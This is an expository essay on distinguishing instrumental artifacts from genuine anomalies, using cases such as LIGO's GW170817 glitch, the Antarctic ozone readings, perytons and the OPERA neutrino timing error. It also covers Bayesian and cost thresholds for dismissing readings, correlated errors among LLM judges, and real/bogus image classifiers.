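The reason was a glitch, a short burst of instrumental noise, 1.1 seconds before the stars merged. It overloaded a converter in Livingston's control system for less than 5 milliseconds and, according to *Modeling compact binary signals and instrumental glitches in gravitational wave data* (2021), peaked at about 150 times the typical noise level. Glitches like this occur in each LIGO detector every few hours, and their cause is unknown. If they come every three hours, about 1% of 100-second signals will overlap one in a given detector, so an overlap was almost certain to happen eventually.

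A signal in only one detector is normally suspect. In the blog post *GW170817—The pot of gold at the end of the rainbow*, a LIGO scientist recalls starting to relax when he saw that the alert came from Hanford alone, because it would probably turn out to be a glitch. He then saw that the estimated false-alarm rate was below one in 9,000 years and, further down the page, that the Fermi space telescope had detected a burst of gamma rays within two seconds of the merger.

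LIGO's scientists then looked at the data themselves. On a plot of frequency against time, merging stars leave a long, rising track as they spiral together, while the glitch was a brief blip. The track was visible at both sites, and at Livingston it began well before the glitch, so the glitch could not have created it. About 40 minutes after the merger, the team told other astronomers that a highly significant event had coincided with the gamma-ray burst. LIGO had never before sent a rapid alert based on a single detector, according to *Multi-messenger Observations of a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017), but the gamma rays justified doing so.

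The quicker of the team's two ways of recovering the Livingston signal was to fade the data smoothly to zero around the glitch and rerun the search. This removed a little over a second of the 100-second signal, and the search then found the event in both detectors. Brian O'Reilly, a lead scientist at Livingston, said in Inside Science's *The Day That Made Cosmic History* (2017) that the probability of a false alarm fell immediately. About five hours after the merger, LIGO and Virgo could send out a map of the source's location, and a telescope in Chile found its visible glow that night.

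The slower method kept more of the signal. Pankow, Chatziioannou and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817*, describe the recorded data as a sum:

*s*(*t*) = *n*(*t*) + *h*(*t*) + *g*(*t*)

Here *n* is ordinary noise, *h* is the gravitational wave and *g* is the glitch. A gravitational wave has to appear in both detectors, with a time delay and relative strength that fit a single position in the sky. The glitch appeared in only one detector, so software could estimate *h* and *g* together and subtract only *g*. The team checked the method by adding simulated waves to data containing similar glitches, and the method recovered the waves' known properties with negligible bias.

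The equation also shows why "artifact or genuine anomaly?" can be the wrong question. The data contained both *g* and *h*, so a verifier that had to give the whole stretch one label would have been wrong either way. The same is true of a weld film on which a scratch lies over a crack.

The recovery depended partly on luck, because the glitch was short compared with the signal. Two heavy black holes would have produced a much shorter signal, and the same glitch could have covered far more of it. Better software did not completely remove the difficulty. *Realtime search for compact binary mergers* (2020) reports that a later version of one automated search, run on the same data, removed the glitch without human help, but its data-quality flags still excluded the surrounding Livingston data. It was able to report the event because its designers had given it a way to report strong candidates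 from a single detector. It estimated that noise at Hanford would resemble such a signal about once in a billion years, although this figure is extrapolated from months of data.

### What happened to the ozone readings?

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply each spring. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone worldwide since 1978, but NASA had not announced any such decline. Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives students the popular explanation that NASA had programmed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the hole only when it rechecked the data after Farman's discovery.

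The software did treat low readings differently. A satellite measures sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere, and the software estimates the ozone by comparing that measurement with standard profiles of how ozone typically varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data at NASA, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the 21 profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (One Dobson unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick.) The software could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them, but they stayed in the record. Gavin Schmidt, who checked the story in 2017 for RealClimate, a climate science blog, puts the lower limit at 180 units.

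People also noticed the flags. Data processing ran about nine months late, so the readings from October 1983 came through in mid-1984 (June according to Bhartia and McPeters, August according to Schmidt). Bhartia and McPeters write that their NASA team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The satellite was well past its one-year design life, so they first suspected the instrument, but they soon ruled that out. They then looked for an independent measurement, as a careful verifier should, and found one at the South Pole station, a source they had trusted for years.

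The South Pole readings were around 300 units, which was normal and about twice the satellite's values, but they were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. The station's scientists did not withdraw them until 1986. Scientists at Halley Bay had correct readings but did not send them to the data centre that NASA used. The satellite team got confirmation in October 1984, when new measurements from the South Pole agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference scheduled for the following August, and Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

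Bhartia and McPeters have reason to favor this version, and they wrote more than thirty years later. Farman, in an interview quoted by a reader at RealClimate, said instead that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. But Farman did not work at NASA, and in the same interview he said that NASA knew about the low values by around January 1985, months before his paper appeared. The summary from December 1984 is stronger evidence than anyone's memory, and it shows that the team had noticed the low values and believed them before Farman's paper was published.

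Some people at NASA may have missed earlier signs of the ozone hole. Kleespies, in *Discovering the ozone hole*, remembers plotting in the winter of 1978 where the ozone calculation had failed. Implausibly low values were one kind of failure, and the failures clustered over the Antarctic. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter. Kleespies recalled this long afterwards, and low values over Antarctica were not new in 1978, since an earlier satellite had occasionally recorded them from 1970 on. A flag for "unreliable" could not distinguish unusual atmospheric conditions from a failing calculation, and there was little pressure to find out which it was until the values changed a great deal.

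The lack of a report from NASA also misled the British team, who for a while counted it as evidence against a finding that NASA had not yet been able to check. According to The Independent, Farman thought a fault at Halley Bay was more likely because NASA had reported no anomaly in its satellite data, and he ordered a new instrument. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether the satellite data confirmed the low values, but his letter went to a centre that launched balloons and did not manage the satellite instruments. The relevant data were also still unprocessed.

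### Fast radio bursts and the microwave oven

Astronomers who study short radio signals had to deal with an artifact that really did look like their discovery. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues announced a burst lasting a few milliseconds, which they had found in old recordings from the Parkes radio telescope in Australia. Its low frequencies arrived later than its high ones. Free electrons in space cause a delay like this, and for two frequencies *f*₁ and *f*₂ in gigahertz it is approximately

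delay in milliseconds = 4.15 × DM × (1/*f*₁² − 1/*f*₂²)

where DM, the dispersion measure, counts the electrons along the path. The Lorimer burst had a DM of about 375, so its signal at 1.2 GHz arrived about 0.39 seconds after its signal at 1.5 GHz. Our own galaxy has far too few electrons in that direction to cause so long a delay, and Lorimer's team concluded that the burst came from well outside it.

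In 2011 Sarah Burke-Spolaor and colleagues reported 16 more signals detected at Parkes with a similar sweep from high to low frequency. The telescope's receiver has 13 beams that point at slightly different parts of the sky. A distant source should be strong in only one beam or a few neighbouring ones, but these signals appeared in all 13 at once, as nearby interference would, so they could not have come from space. The team called them perytons. Many had delays close to that of the Lorimer burst, and some astronomers began to suspect that the burst was also interference.

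The doubt was reasonable because there was only one burst, from one telescope, and that telescope was known to record imitations. But the Lorimer burst had appeared in only a few of the telescope's beams, which was already a reason to be cautious about dismissing it. Further bursts at Parkes in 2013, with a wide range of delays, added to the evidence that it was real. In 2014, astronomers reported a burst detected by the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which could not have come from a kitchen in Australia.

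In 2015 Emily Petroff and colleagues found the source of the perytons. A new interference monitor at Parkes had picked up emission at 2.4 GHz, the frequency of microwave ovens, at the same moments as three perytons. The team then deliberately produced perytons by opening an oven door while the oven was still running. The oven explained why perytons came mostly during working hours and appeared in every beam, but not why other signals appeared in only a few beams and at any time of day. Identifying the artifact therefore strengthened the case for the real bursts. By 2017 astronomers had traced one repeating source to a small galaxy about three billion light years away.

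### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

Verifiers who have read only about dismissed discoveries may become too reluctant to blame the instrument, and the OPERA experiment is a useful counterexample. It timed neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, over the 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. In September 2011 the team announced that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was very unlikely to explain the result.

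However, statistical significance does not rule out a faulty clock. The team had spent months looking for a mistake before it published the result and asked others to examine it. It also repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed a doubt about how it had matched departures to arrivals. The neutrinos still arrived about 60 nanoseconds early, but the repeat used the same timing equipment, so it could not have revealed a fault in it.

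There was evidence against OPERA's result from the start. In 1987 astronomers detected neutrinos from an exploding star more than 160,000 light years away, a few hours before its light. If those neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by the proportion that OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. This was a good reason to suspect the instrument first, though it was not conclusive because OPERA's neutrinos had far more energy.

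In February 2012 the OPERA team reported that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal to its main clock had not been fully connected. The poor connection delayed the signal and made the neutrinos look early. A clock running slightly off its correct rate had partly hidden the effect. Physicists worked out when the fault began and ended by using cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both OPERA and another detector in the same laboratory. The particles' recorded times had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and stayed shifted until the end of 2011. In March 2012 ICARUS, a separate experiment at Gran Sasso, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found no difference between their speed and the speed of light.

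OPERA's team handled the anomaly better than the publicity suggested. It left the cause open and invited checks, which is what an "unresolved" verdict should involve. But it could have compared its clock with the neighbouring detector's before announcing the result, because most of the cosmic-ray records already existed. Two of its leaders resigned in 2012 after the error became public, which may make other teams less willing to publish a result they cannot explain.

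### Who could close the question

These cases are famous because somebody eventually found the answer. They exclude wrongful dismissals that nobody reopened, so we can't use them to estimate how often such mistakes happen. We can still use them to compare the conditions in which people got stuck.

| Case | What people assumed | Check that could expose the error | Who could close the question |
|---|---|---|---|
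| Hubble mirror | The most precise instrument was right | Comparing the three sets of fringes | One division of Perkin-Elmer |
| GW170817 | Data around a glitch were unusable | Inspecting the data and cutting out the glitch | Software at first, then LIGO's scientists |
| Nimbus-7 ozone | The South Pole readings were right | Readings from another station or season | NASA's ozone team, but others were measuring too |
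| Fast radio bursts | Signals that look alike share a cause | Comparing beams and using another telescope | No single group |
| OPERA neutrinos | The timing equipment worked | Comparing clocks with another detector | OPERA, which asked outsiders to check |

In the Hubble and ozone cases, people trusted a reference that was wrong. NASA's ozone scientists had better reason to, because the South Pole station was a separate instrument with a good record, whereas Perkin-Elmer's engineers used the instrument under suspicion to judge the instruments that contradicted it. The ozone scientists kept the satellite readings and waited for another measurement, which delayed them by months and lost them the credit for the discovery. Perkin-Elmer decided which side was wrong and stopped investigating, and the error lasted nine years and was still in the telescope when it went into orbit.

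The missing step was usually to compare two existing results and ask whether the proposed fault could account for the whole difference. Money and technology were rarely the obstacle. Perkin-Elmer had photographs of the curved fringes, LIGO had already recorded the Livingston signal, and the original recording of the Lorimer burst contained its beam pattern. The ozone team is the partial exception, since the correct readings existed but the team did not have them.

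Whether such mistakes were caught depended a good deal on who could see the conflicting evidence. The people at Perkin-Elmer who doubted the Hubble mirror had nobody outside their division to tell, and the managers who heard them were responsible for finishing it on time. LIGO's software also rejected the Livingston data on its own, but the raw data remained available, a second observatory had sent an alert, and scientists could overrule the software within the hour. An automated verifier can likewise keep the data it rejects open to review. If it discards what it has labelled an artifact, or reports only the readings that pass, its mistakes will be as hard to find as Perkin-Elmer's.

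## How much evidence justifies dismissing an anomaly?

A verifier can rarely prove that an indication is harmless, so it has to decide when the remaining doubt is small enough to stop. That depends on how likely a genuine anomaly still is after the checks, and on how much worse it would be to miss one than to keep investigating.

### Bayes' rule with three causes

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating probabilities after a check. The verifier takes the probability of each cause before the check (the prior) and multiplies it by the chance that this cause would produce the result. It then divides each product by the sum of them all, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

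P(cause given result) = P(cause) × P(result given cause) / sum of these products over all causes

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, 90% of an inspection team's indications are artifacts, 9% are benign structure and 1% are genuine anomalies. When the team repeats a measurement on a second instrument, an artifact has a 5% chance of appearing again, because the second instrument probably lacks the fault that caused it. Benign structure and genuine anomalies each have a 90% chance of appearing again.

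| Cause | Prior | Chance of repeating | Probability after a repeat | Probability after a failed repeat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Artifact | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 / 0.135 = 0.33 | 0.855 / 0.865 = 0.988 |
| Benign structure | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.081 / 0.135 = 0.60 | 0.009 / 0.865 = 0.010 |
| Genuine anomaly | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 / 0.135 = 0.07 | 0.001 / 0.865 = 0.0012 |

If the reading repeats, the probability of an artifact falls from 0.90 to 0.33. It stays that high because artifacts were so common before the repeat. The probability of a genuine anomaly rises almost sevenfold, but benign structure is still nine times as likely. More repeats would not change that ratio, because genuine anomalies and benign structure repeat equally often. To tell them apart, the team needs a check on which they differ, such as comparing the mark with the drawing of the weld.

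The priors are the weakest part of the calculation. They usually come from a team's own past cases, where any genuine anomalies the team wrongly dismissed are recorded as artifacts. These errors make the team's prior for a genuine anomaly too low, which makes the next wrongful dismissal easier to justify.

### What a miss costs

Let *p* be the probability of a genuine anomaly, *I* the cost of investigating and *M* the cost of a miss. A verifier that dismisses the reading has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. One that investigates pays *I* whatever the cause turns out to be. Dismissal is therefore the cheaper choice only when

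*p* < *I* / *M*

If a miss is 200 times as bad as an investigation, the limit is 1/200, or 0.005. After a failed repeat, *p* is 0.0012, so the team can dismiss the reading. After a successful repeat, *p* is 0.07, so the team has to keep investigating. An unchecked reading is 90% likely to be an artifact, but the team can't dismiss it either, because the harm from a miss comes entirely from the 1% chance that the anomaly is genuine, and that prior of 0.01 is twice the limit.

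Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, review a version that Pauker and Kassirer proposed almost fifty years ago, in which a doctor acts when the probability of disease exceeds

*p*\* = 1 / (*r* + 1)

Here *r* is the extra loss from wrongly doing nothing divided by the extra loss from wrongly acting. In the example, a miss has a loss of 200 and an investigation has a loss of 1, so the extra loss is 199 for wrongly doing nothing and 1 for investigating needlessly. This makes *r* 199 and *p*\* 0.005, as before.

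Costs are often hard to state, so Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability and working out how lopsided the costs would have to be to change the decision. After the failed repeat, a miss would have to cost more than 865 times as much as an investigation to justify investigating. A team that can't agree whether the true ratio is 50 or 500 can still agree to dismiss the reading, because both are below 865.

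The rule assumes that investigations detect every genuine anomaly they examine. If they detect only half, they prevent only half the expected loss, and the limit doubles to 0.01. When misses do this much harm, it would usually make more sense to improve the investigations than to dismiss more anomalies, even though the higher limit seems to justify more dismissals.

### Faults that come and go

The failed repeat was good evidence only because genuine anomalies nearly always repeated. Suppose instead that the genuine anomaly is intermittent, like a loose wire, and repeats 30% of the time. It then has a 70% chance of not repeating, and its probability after a failed repeat is

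0.01 × 0.70 / (0.855 + 0.009 + 0.007) = 0.008

This probability is above the limit of 0.005, so the same result no longer justifies dismissal. A second failed repeat would bring it down to 0.006 and a third to 0.004, if the repeats are independent. Three attempts within a minute probably are not independent, because the wire may stay in contact throughout.

Maintenance crews often cannot reproduce a reported failure, so they label the part "no fault found." According to NCMS's *Taking Aim at Hard-to-Hit, Intermittent Wiring Faults with Improved Test Equipment*, such cases cost the US Department of Defense about $2 billion a year, and intermittent faults are the main cause. Before counting a failed repeat as evidence against an anomaly, a verifier should therefore estimate how often a genuine one would repeat under the same conditions.

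### Checks that share a fault

Suppose the reading has repeated on the second instrument and then repeats on a third. If the two instruments have nothing in common, an artifact has only a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 chance of appearing on both, and the probability that the reading is an artifact drops to 0.03. But if they run the same processing software, an artifact that appears on one might have an 80% chance of appearing on the other. The probability of an artifact is then 0.31, barely lower than the 0.33 after the first repeat.

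Statisticians summarise this with an effective number of checks. For *n* checks whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

In the example, *ρ* is about 0.79, so the two repeats count as about 1.1 independent ones. As *n* grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/*ρ*.

This matters for AI verifiers because developers often ask several language models to judge the same case and trust the verdict if they agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth only about 1.4 independent ones, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*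 (2025) reports the same tendency on a larger scale, and finds that the errors of two models tend to coincide more when the models are more accurate.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together, they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, who were divided on some questions, so a few of the errors may be debatable. Even so, a team would be badly mistaken to treat a unanimous verdict of "artifact" as near-certain.

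Adding weaker but different judges helps only up to a point. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number, which measures how much independent information a panel has, rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. The effective number doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

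### When to abstain

The verdict "unresolved" has a long history in pattern recognition, where researchers call it the reject option. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should use it. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If the most probable answer has probability *p*_max, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*_max, so the classifier should abstain when

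*p*_max < 1 − *c*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and *c* = 0.2, in which the classifier answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. With the same *c*, the inspection team would abstain after the successful repeat, because its best answer, benign structure, has a probability of only 0.60.

But Chow's rule in this form is unsafe for dismissals because it treats all errors as equally serious. The probability that a reading is an artifact is 0.90 before any check, so a verifier that followed the rule would dismiss every reading without examining it. The cost rule prevents this because it uses only the probability that the reading is a genuine anomaly.

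Medicine combines the two ideas by using a pair of thresholds, also from Pauker and Kassirer, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor rules the disease out. If it is above the upper one, the doctor treats the disease, and if it is in between, the doctor orders another test. The thresholds depend on how accurate that test is, since there is no reason to order a test that could not change the decision.

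Abstaining is more useful when the verifier also gives its reason. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where known classes overlap, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. If a crack and a designed step look the same on film, more films of both will not help, so the verifier needs a different kind of measurement. A novel case may come from a broken sensor or be something nobody has seen before.

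### Can a verifier rely on a model's stated confidence?

These rules need probabilities, which an AI model will readily generate. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy. Calibration addresses the errors more directly by adjusting the probabilities until they match observed frequencies. If a calibrated verifier assigns a 90% probability to each of many conclusions, about 90% of them will be correct.

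ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how confident they were. They used the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Somebody who guesses among four options and honestly says "25%" scores 0.1875 on average, and lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, but five did worse than the honest guesser. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better, but the spread is wide enough that a user should test a model before relying on its figures.

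A dismissal also depends on very small probabilities, which are the hardest to check. Suppose a verifier gives each of 600 cases a less than 0.5% chance of being a genuine anomaly, and a team investigates them all and finds none. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. So it takes roughly 600 settled cases, with no genuine anomalies, to support the verifier's estimate with the usual 95% confidence. A general test of 200 questions is too small, and accuracy on quiz questions may not predict accuracy on welds.

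### When the true cause is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed causes, even if none of them is true. Suppose the team moves the X-ray source and the mark shifts in a way that each of the three causes would produce only one time in a thousand. Because the result is equally unlikely under all three, their probabilities stay at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. An artifact is still rated the most probable explanation, although no explanation on the list fits the result.

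Adding a fourth cause, "something else", changes this. If it has a prior of 0.01, taken from the artifact's 0.90, and a 10% chance of producing such a shift, its probability rises to about 0.50. The 10% is a guess, since nobody can work out what an unspecified cause would do. But the verifier can detect that every listed cause made the result very unlikely, and abstain for that reason.

AI models have a similar weakness. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no option was valid, and explained that they would lose a point for a wrong choice but not for abstaining. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. Ignorance does not fully explain this, because the models also chose wrong options on questions they had always answered correctly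 when the right option was there.

The wording of the instruction mattered more than the size of the penalty, which made little difference. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had reliably solved. This fell to 9% when the prompt explained that there might be no valid option. A verifier's instructions should therefore state that the true cause may be missing from the list, though this will not remove the problem.

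When a model's probabilities must add up to 1, a high probability for one option may mean only that the other options looked worse. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested "decision models", which assign a probability to each option instead of writing text. Given lists with no correct option, two of these models still assigned the top-ranked option an average probability between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and the dataset.

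### How LIGO vetted GW170817

LIGO's handling of the neutron-star merger GW170817 shows how a team can test for artifacts when it cannot repeat the event. Analysts usually estimate false alarms by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's and counting how often noise happens to match. That estimate was not enough for GW170817. *Environmental Noise in Advanced LIGO Detectors* (2021) explains that this method does not account for noise that reaches both detectors from a common source, such as a distant lightning strike.

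In *H1 L1 PEM vetting report for the Aug. 17, 2017 BNS candidate*, Schofield, Nguyen and colleagues examined the sensors that monitor vibration, magnetic fields, radio waves and other disturbances around each detector. They first checked whether the sensors had been working. One accelerometer on the main laser's table at Hanford had failed, but five others measured the table's motion. A sensitive magnetometer and a radio scanner at Hanford were also not working, so the team used data from outside observatories.

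A sensor that records nothing is evidence against a disturbance only if it would have picked that disturbance up. LIGO tests this by deliberately shaking the equipment, playing loud sounds and generating magnetic fields. According to *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO relevant to gravitational wave signal* (2016), these tests confirm that the sensors respond to such disturbances more strongly than the detector does.

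The team then looked for a sensor whose record matched the signal. The merger lasted so long that more than 100 disturbances overlapped it, but none rose in frequency over time as the signal did. Overlap in time alone is weak evidence, because a team that searches enough records will find unlikely coincidences. When LIGO made its first detection in 2015, an exceptionally powerful lightning strike hit Burkina Faso at the same moment, which had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Investigators studied similar strikes and found that they had no effect on the detectors.

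Finally, the team asked whether any of the disturbances could have coupled into the detector strongly enough to matter. The deliberate tests provide a coupling factor at each frequency:

coupling = √[(*Y*₁² − *Y*₀²) / (*X*₁² − *X*₀²)]

Here *X* is the sensor's reading and *Y* is the detector's. A 1 marks readings from the test, and a 0 marks readings from a quiet period. Multiplying a disturbance by its coupling factor predicts its effect on the detector. For example, a jolt in Hanford's mains voltage had a signal-to-noise ratio of 38 and a coupling factor of at most 0.033 on that scale, so it could have added at most about 1.3 to the detector's ratio. The largest estimate for any disturbance was 4, while the merger's ratio at Hanford was 18.8.

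Schofield and colleagues also argued against specific causes. Radio signals from distant lightning fall in frequency, whereas the merger's signal rose. Synchronised electronics would have disturbed both sites at the same instant, but the signal reached them with a delay that fits travel at the speed of light. Schofield and colleagues concluded that there was "no reason to veto the candidate". They did not rule out some contribution from the environment, because several disturbances exceeded a tenth of the detector's background noise, the level below which LIGO rules out any effect.

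Many coupling factors are only upper limits, because even the strongest test produced no visible response in the detector. An upper limit can rule out a cause if even the largest possible effect is too small, but it can't show that the cause was responsible. A verifier that treats an upper limit as proof of a cause will attribute genuine signals to the environment whenever nobody has measured the coupling well.

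### An order of work

A verifier should start with steps that use few resources and destroy nothing, and check early whether later results will be meaningful. It can stop once the probability of a genuine anomaly falls below the limit at which more checking is worth the resources, but it must still record and audit the dismissal.

1. Preserve the data. Copy the raw reading, the settings and the time before touching anything, because a restart or recalibration may erase the only trace of an intermittent fault.
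2. Check the instrument. Find out whether it was working at that moment and whether it could have shown a genuine anomaly. If it had a fault, work out whether the fault was large enough to explain the whole reading.
3. Repeat the measurement with nothing changed, to see whether the cause was a passing one.
4. Change the instrument. Choose one that shares as little as possible with the first, including its software, its calibration and the person who operates it.
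5. Test a named cause. Write down what it predicts before looking. In the intermittent example, suppose that the test comes out positive for 30% of artifacts but only 2% of real features, since a scratch can lie over a crack. A positive result lowers the probability of a genuine anomaly from 0.008 to about 0.0005, far more than another failed repeat would.
6. Record the verdict, including "unresolved" where it applies, with the evidence, the estimated probability and what would reopen the case. Keep the data available.
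7. Audit a random sample of dismissals, using a method that the original checks did not use. Otherwise the audit will repeat their mistakes.

The audit has to be larger than most teams would expect. In the first example, the team dismisses 865 of every 1,000 readings. Auditing 5% of those dismissals covers 43 readings, so the team would need about fourteen such batches, with no genuine anomalies in any of them, to reach the 600 cases that support a limit of 0.5%.

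### Won't this exhaust the investigators?

Investigators have limited time, and too many false alarms make them careless. *Intermittently Failing Tests in the Embedded Systems Domain* (2020) notes that unreliable software tests can waste time, hide other bugs and lead people to ignore failures. A rule that sent every odd reading to an expert might therefore catch fewer genuine anomalies than a more selective one.

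But the procedure does not require a full investigation of every reading. Suppose a repeat measurement costs 0.1, an investigation costs 1, and a miss costs 200. The table gives the expected cost of 1,000 readings, assuming an investigation never misses a genuine anomaly.

| Policy | Genuine anomalies repeat 90% of the time | Genuine anomalies repeat 30% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dismiss everything | 2,000 | 2,000 |
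| Investigate everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repeat first, then investigate only what repeats | 435 | 1,629 |

In the first case, the quick check cuts investigations from 1,000 to 135 but misses one genuine anomaly in ten. In the second, it misses seven in ten, so the team would do better to investigate everything. The objection is therefore a good argument for quick checks only if they rarely miss genuine anomalies.

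LIGO has automated much of its vetting in this way. In its first two observing runs, experts examined every candidate by hand. The first automated tool, used in the third run, raised many false alarms, often because it relied on upper limits that overestimated how strongly disturbances couple to the detector. *Automated Evaluation of Environmental Coupling for Advanced LIGO Gravitational Wave Detections* (Helmling-Cornell, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a replacement that considers only disturbances at the times and frequencies of the signal. It also lowers any predicted effect that exceeds what the detector recorded just before the event. Running it on 79 events from the third run required 149 checks, because most events involved both detectors, and only six checks met the threshold for sending a case to an expert.

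A manual check of the three most suspicious cases found no contamination. In one, a magnetometer had recorded a disturbance during the signal, but stronger disturbances at the same frequency shortly before or after had left no trace in the detector. All 79 events were already likely to be real, so the result shows that the tool saves work but gives little evidence of how often it would miss contamination.

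Sometimes a team will still have more suspicious readings than it has people to examine them. Investigating one reading then also means giving up whatever the investigator would have found elsewhere, so the limit for dismissal rises, and the team should start with the readings that have the highest expected harm from a miss. It should label the rest "unresolved" so that they do not count as artifacts when it next estimates its priors.

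## How are AI verifiers trained to make the distinction?

An infrared camera called WINTER, on a one-metre telescope in California, records about 20,000 possible new objects on a typical night. In *A data processing pipeline for the WINTER near-infrared surveyor*, Karambelkar, Stein and colleagues (2026) tagged only about one in 700 of WINTER's detections as real. Astronomers cannot check every detection by eye, so they train classifiers to sort them into "real" and "bogus". Because the classifiers learn from labelled examples, they also learn any mistakes and coincidences in the labels.

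### How subtraction finds new objects and creates artifacts

To find an exploding star, or supernova, astronomers photograph a patch of sky and subtract an older reference image of the same patch. Anything unchanged should cancel out, leaving a new object as a bright dot in the difference image. Before subtracting, software lines up the two images, matches their brightness, and blurs the sharper one, because the atmosphere smears starlight more on some nights than on others.

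Small errors in these steps leave marks. Suppose a star's brightness along a row of pixels is 0, 50, 100, 50, 0, 0 in the reference image. If the new image is misaligned by one pixel, the values become 0, 0, 50, 100, 50, 0. Subtracting the reference gives 0, −50, −50, 50, 50, 0, a dark patch beside a bright one, although nothing in the sky has changed. WINTER's alignment is usually good to about a fifth of a pixel, but the leftover error grows with the star's brightness, so a slightly misaligned bright star can still leave a stronger mark than a faint supernova.

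Lee, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Point Source Injection Strategies on KMTNet Real/Bogus Classification*, describe other common artifacts from KMTNet, a network of three telescopes in Chile, South Africa and Australia:

- **Wrong blurring.** If the reference image is locally blurrier than the new one, the software sharpens it instead of blurring it, and the subtraction leaves false dots.
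- **Saturated stars.** A very bright star overloads the detector, so its recorded shape is wrong and does not cancel.
- **Filled-in pixels.** Software replaces bad pixels with values from their neighbours, and these estimates may not match between the two images.
- **Cosmic rays.** High-energy particles hit the detector and leave sharp, irregular marks.

A classifier usually receives three small cutouts centred on the detection, one each from the new, reference and difference images. A dot in the difference image could be a supernova if the reference shows nothing there, but it is probably a cosmic ray if the new image shows a thin streak. Most classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of learned weights across the cutouts to detect shapes, then combine the results into one score. During training, software compares each score with its label and adjusts the weights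 to reduce the error.

### Why rejecting 99% of artifacts is not enough

WINTER's training data contained 252 real detections and 184,407 bogus ones. A classifier that labeled everything bogus would be right 99.86% of the time but miss every real detection. To prevent this, Karambelkar and colleagues used a random sample of 20,160 bogus detections and added rotated and mirrored copies of the real ones. They count 16 versions of each real detection, although only eight differ, because mirroring a square image both horizontally and vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. The resulting training set had five bogus examples for every real one.

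The team then divided the detections into five groups and scored each group with a network trained on the other four. The network rejected 99% of the bogus detections and kept 90% of the real ones. A second classifier, which combined the network's score with other information, kept the same share of real detections but rejected 99.8% of the bogus ones. The table shows the results of applying these rates to the full set.

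| | Real detections kept | Bogus detections passed | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No classifier | 252 | 184,407 | 0.14% |
| Image classifier | 227 | 1,844 | 11% |
| Image score plus other information | 227 | 369 | 38% |

With the image classifier alone, about eight of every nine detections that pass are still bogus, because 1% of the many bogus detections is far more than 90% of the few real ones. Raising the rejection rate from 99% to 99.8% removes four fifths of the remaining false alarms. Karambelkar and colleagues report a final precision of about 40%.

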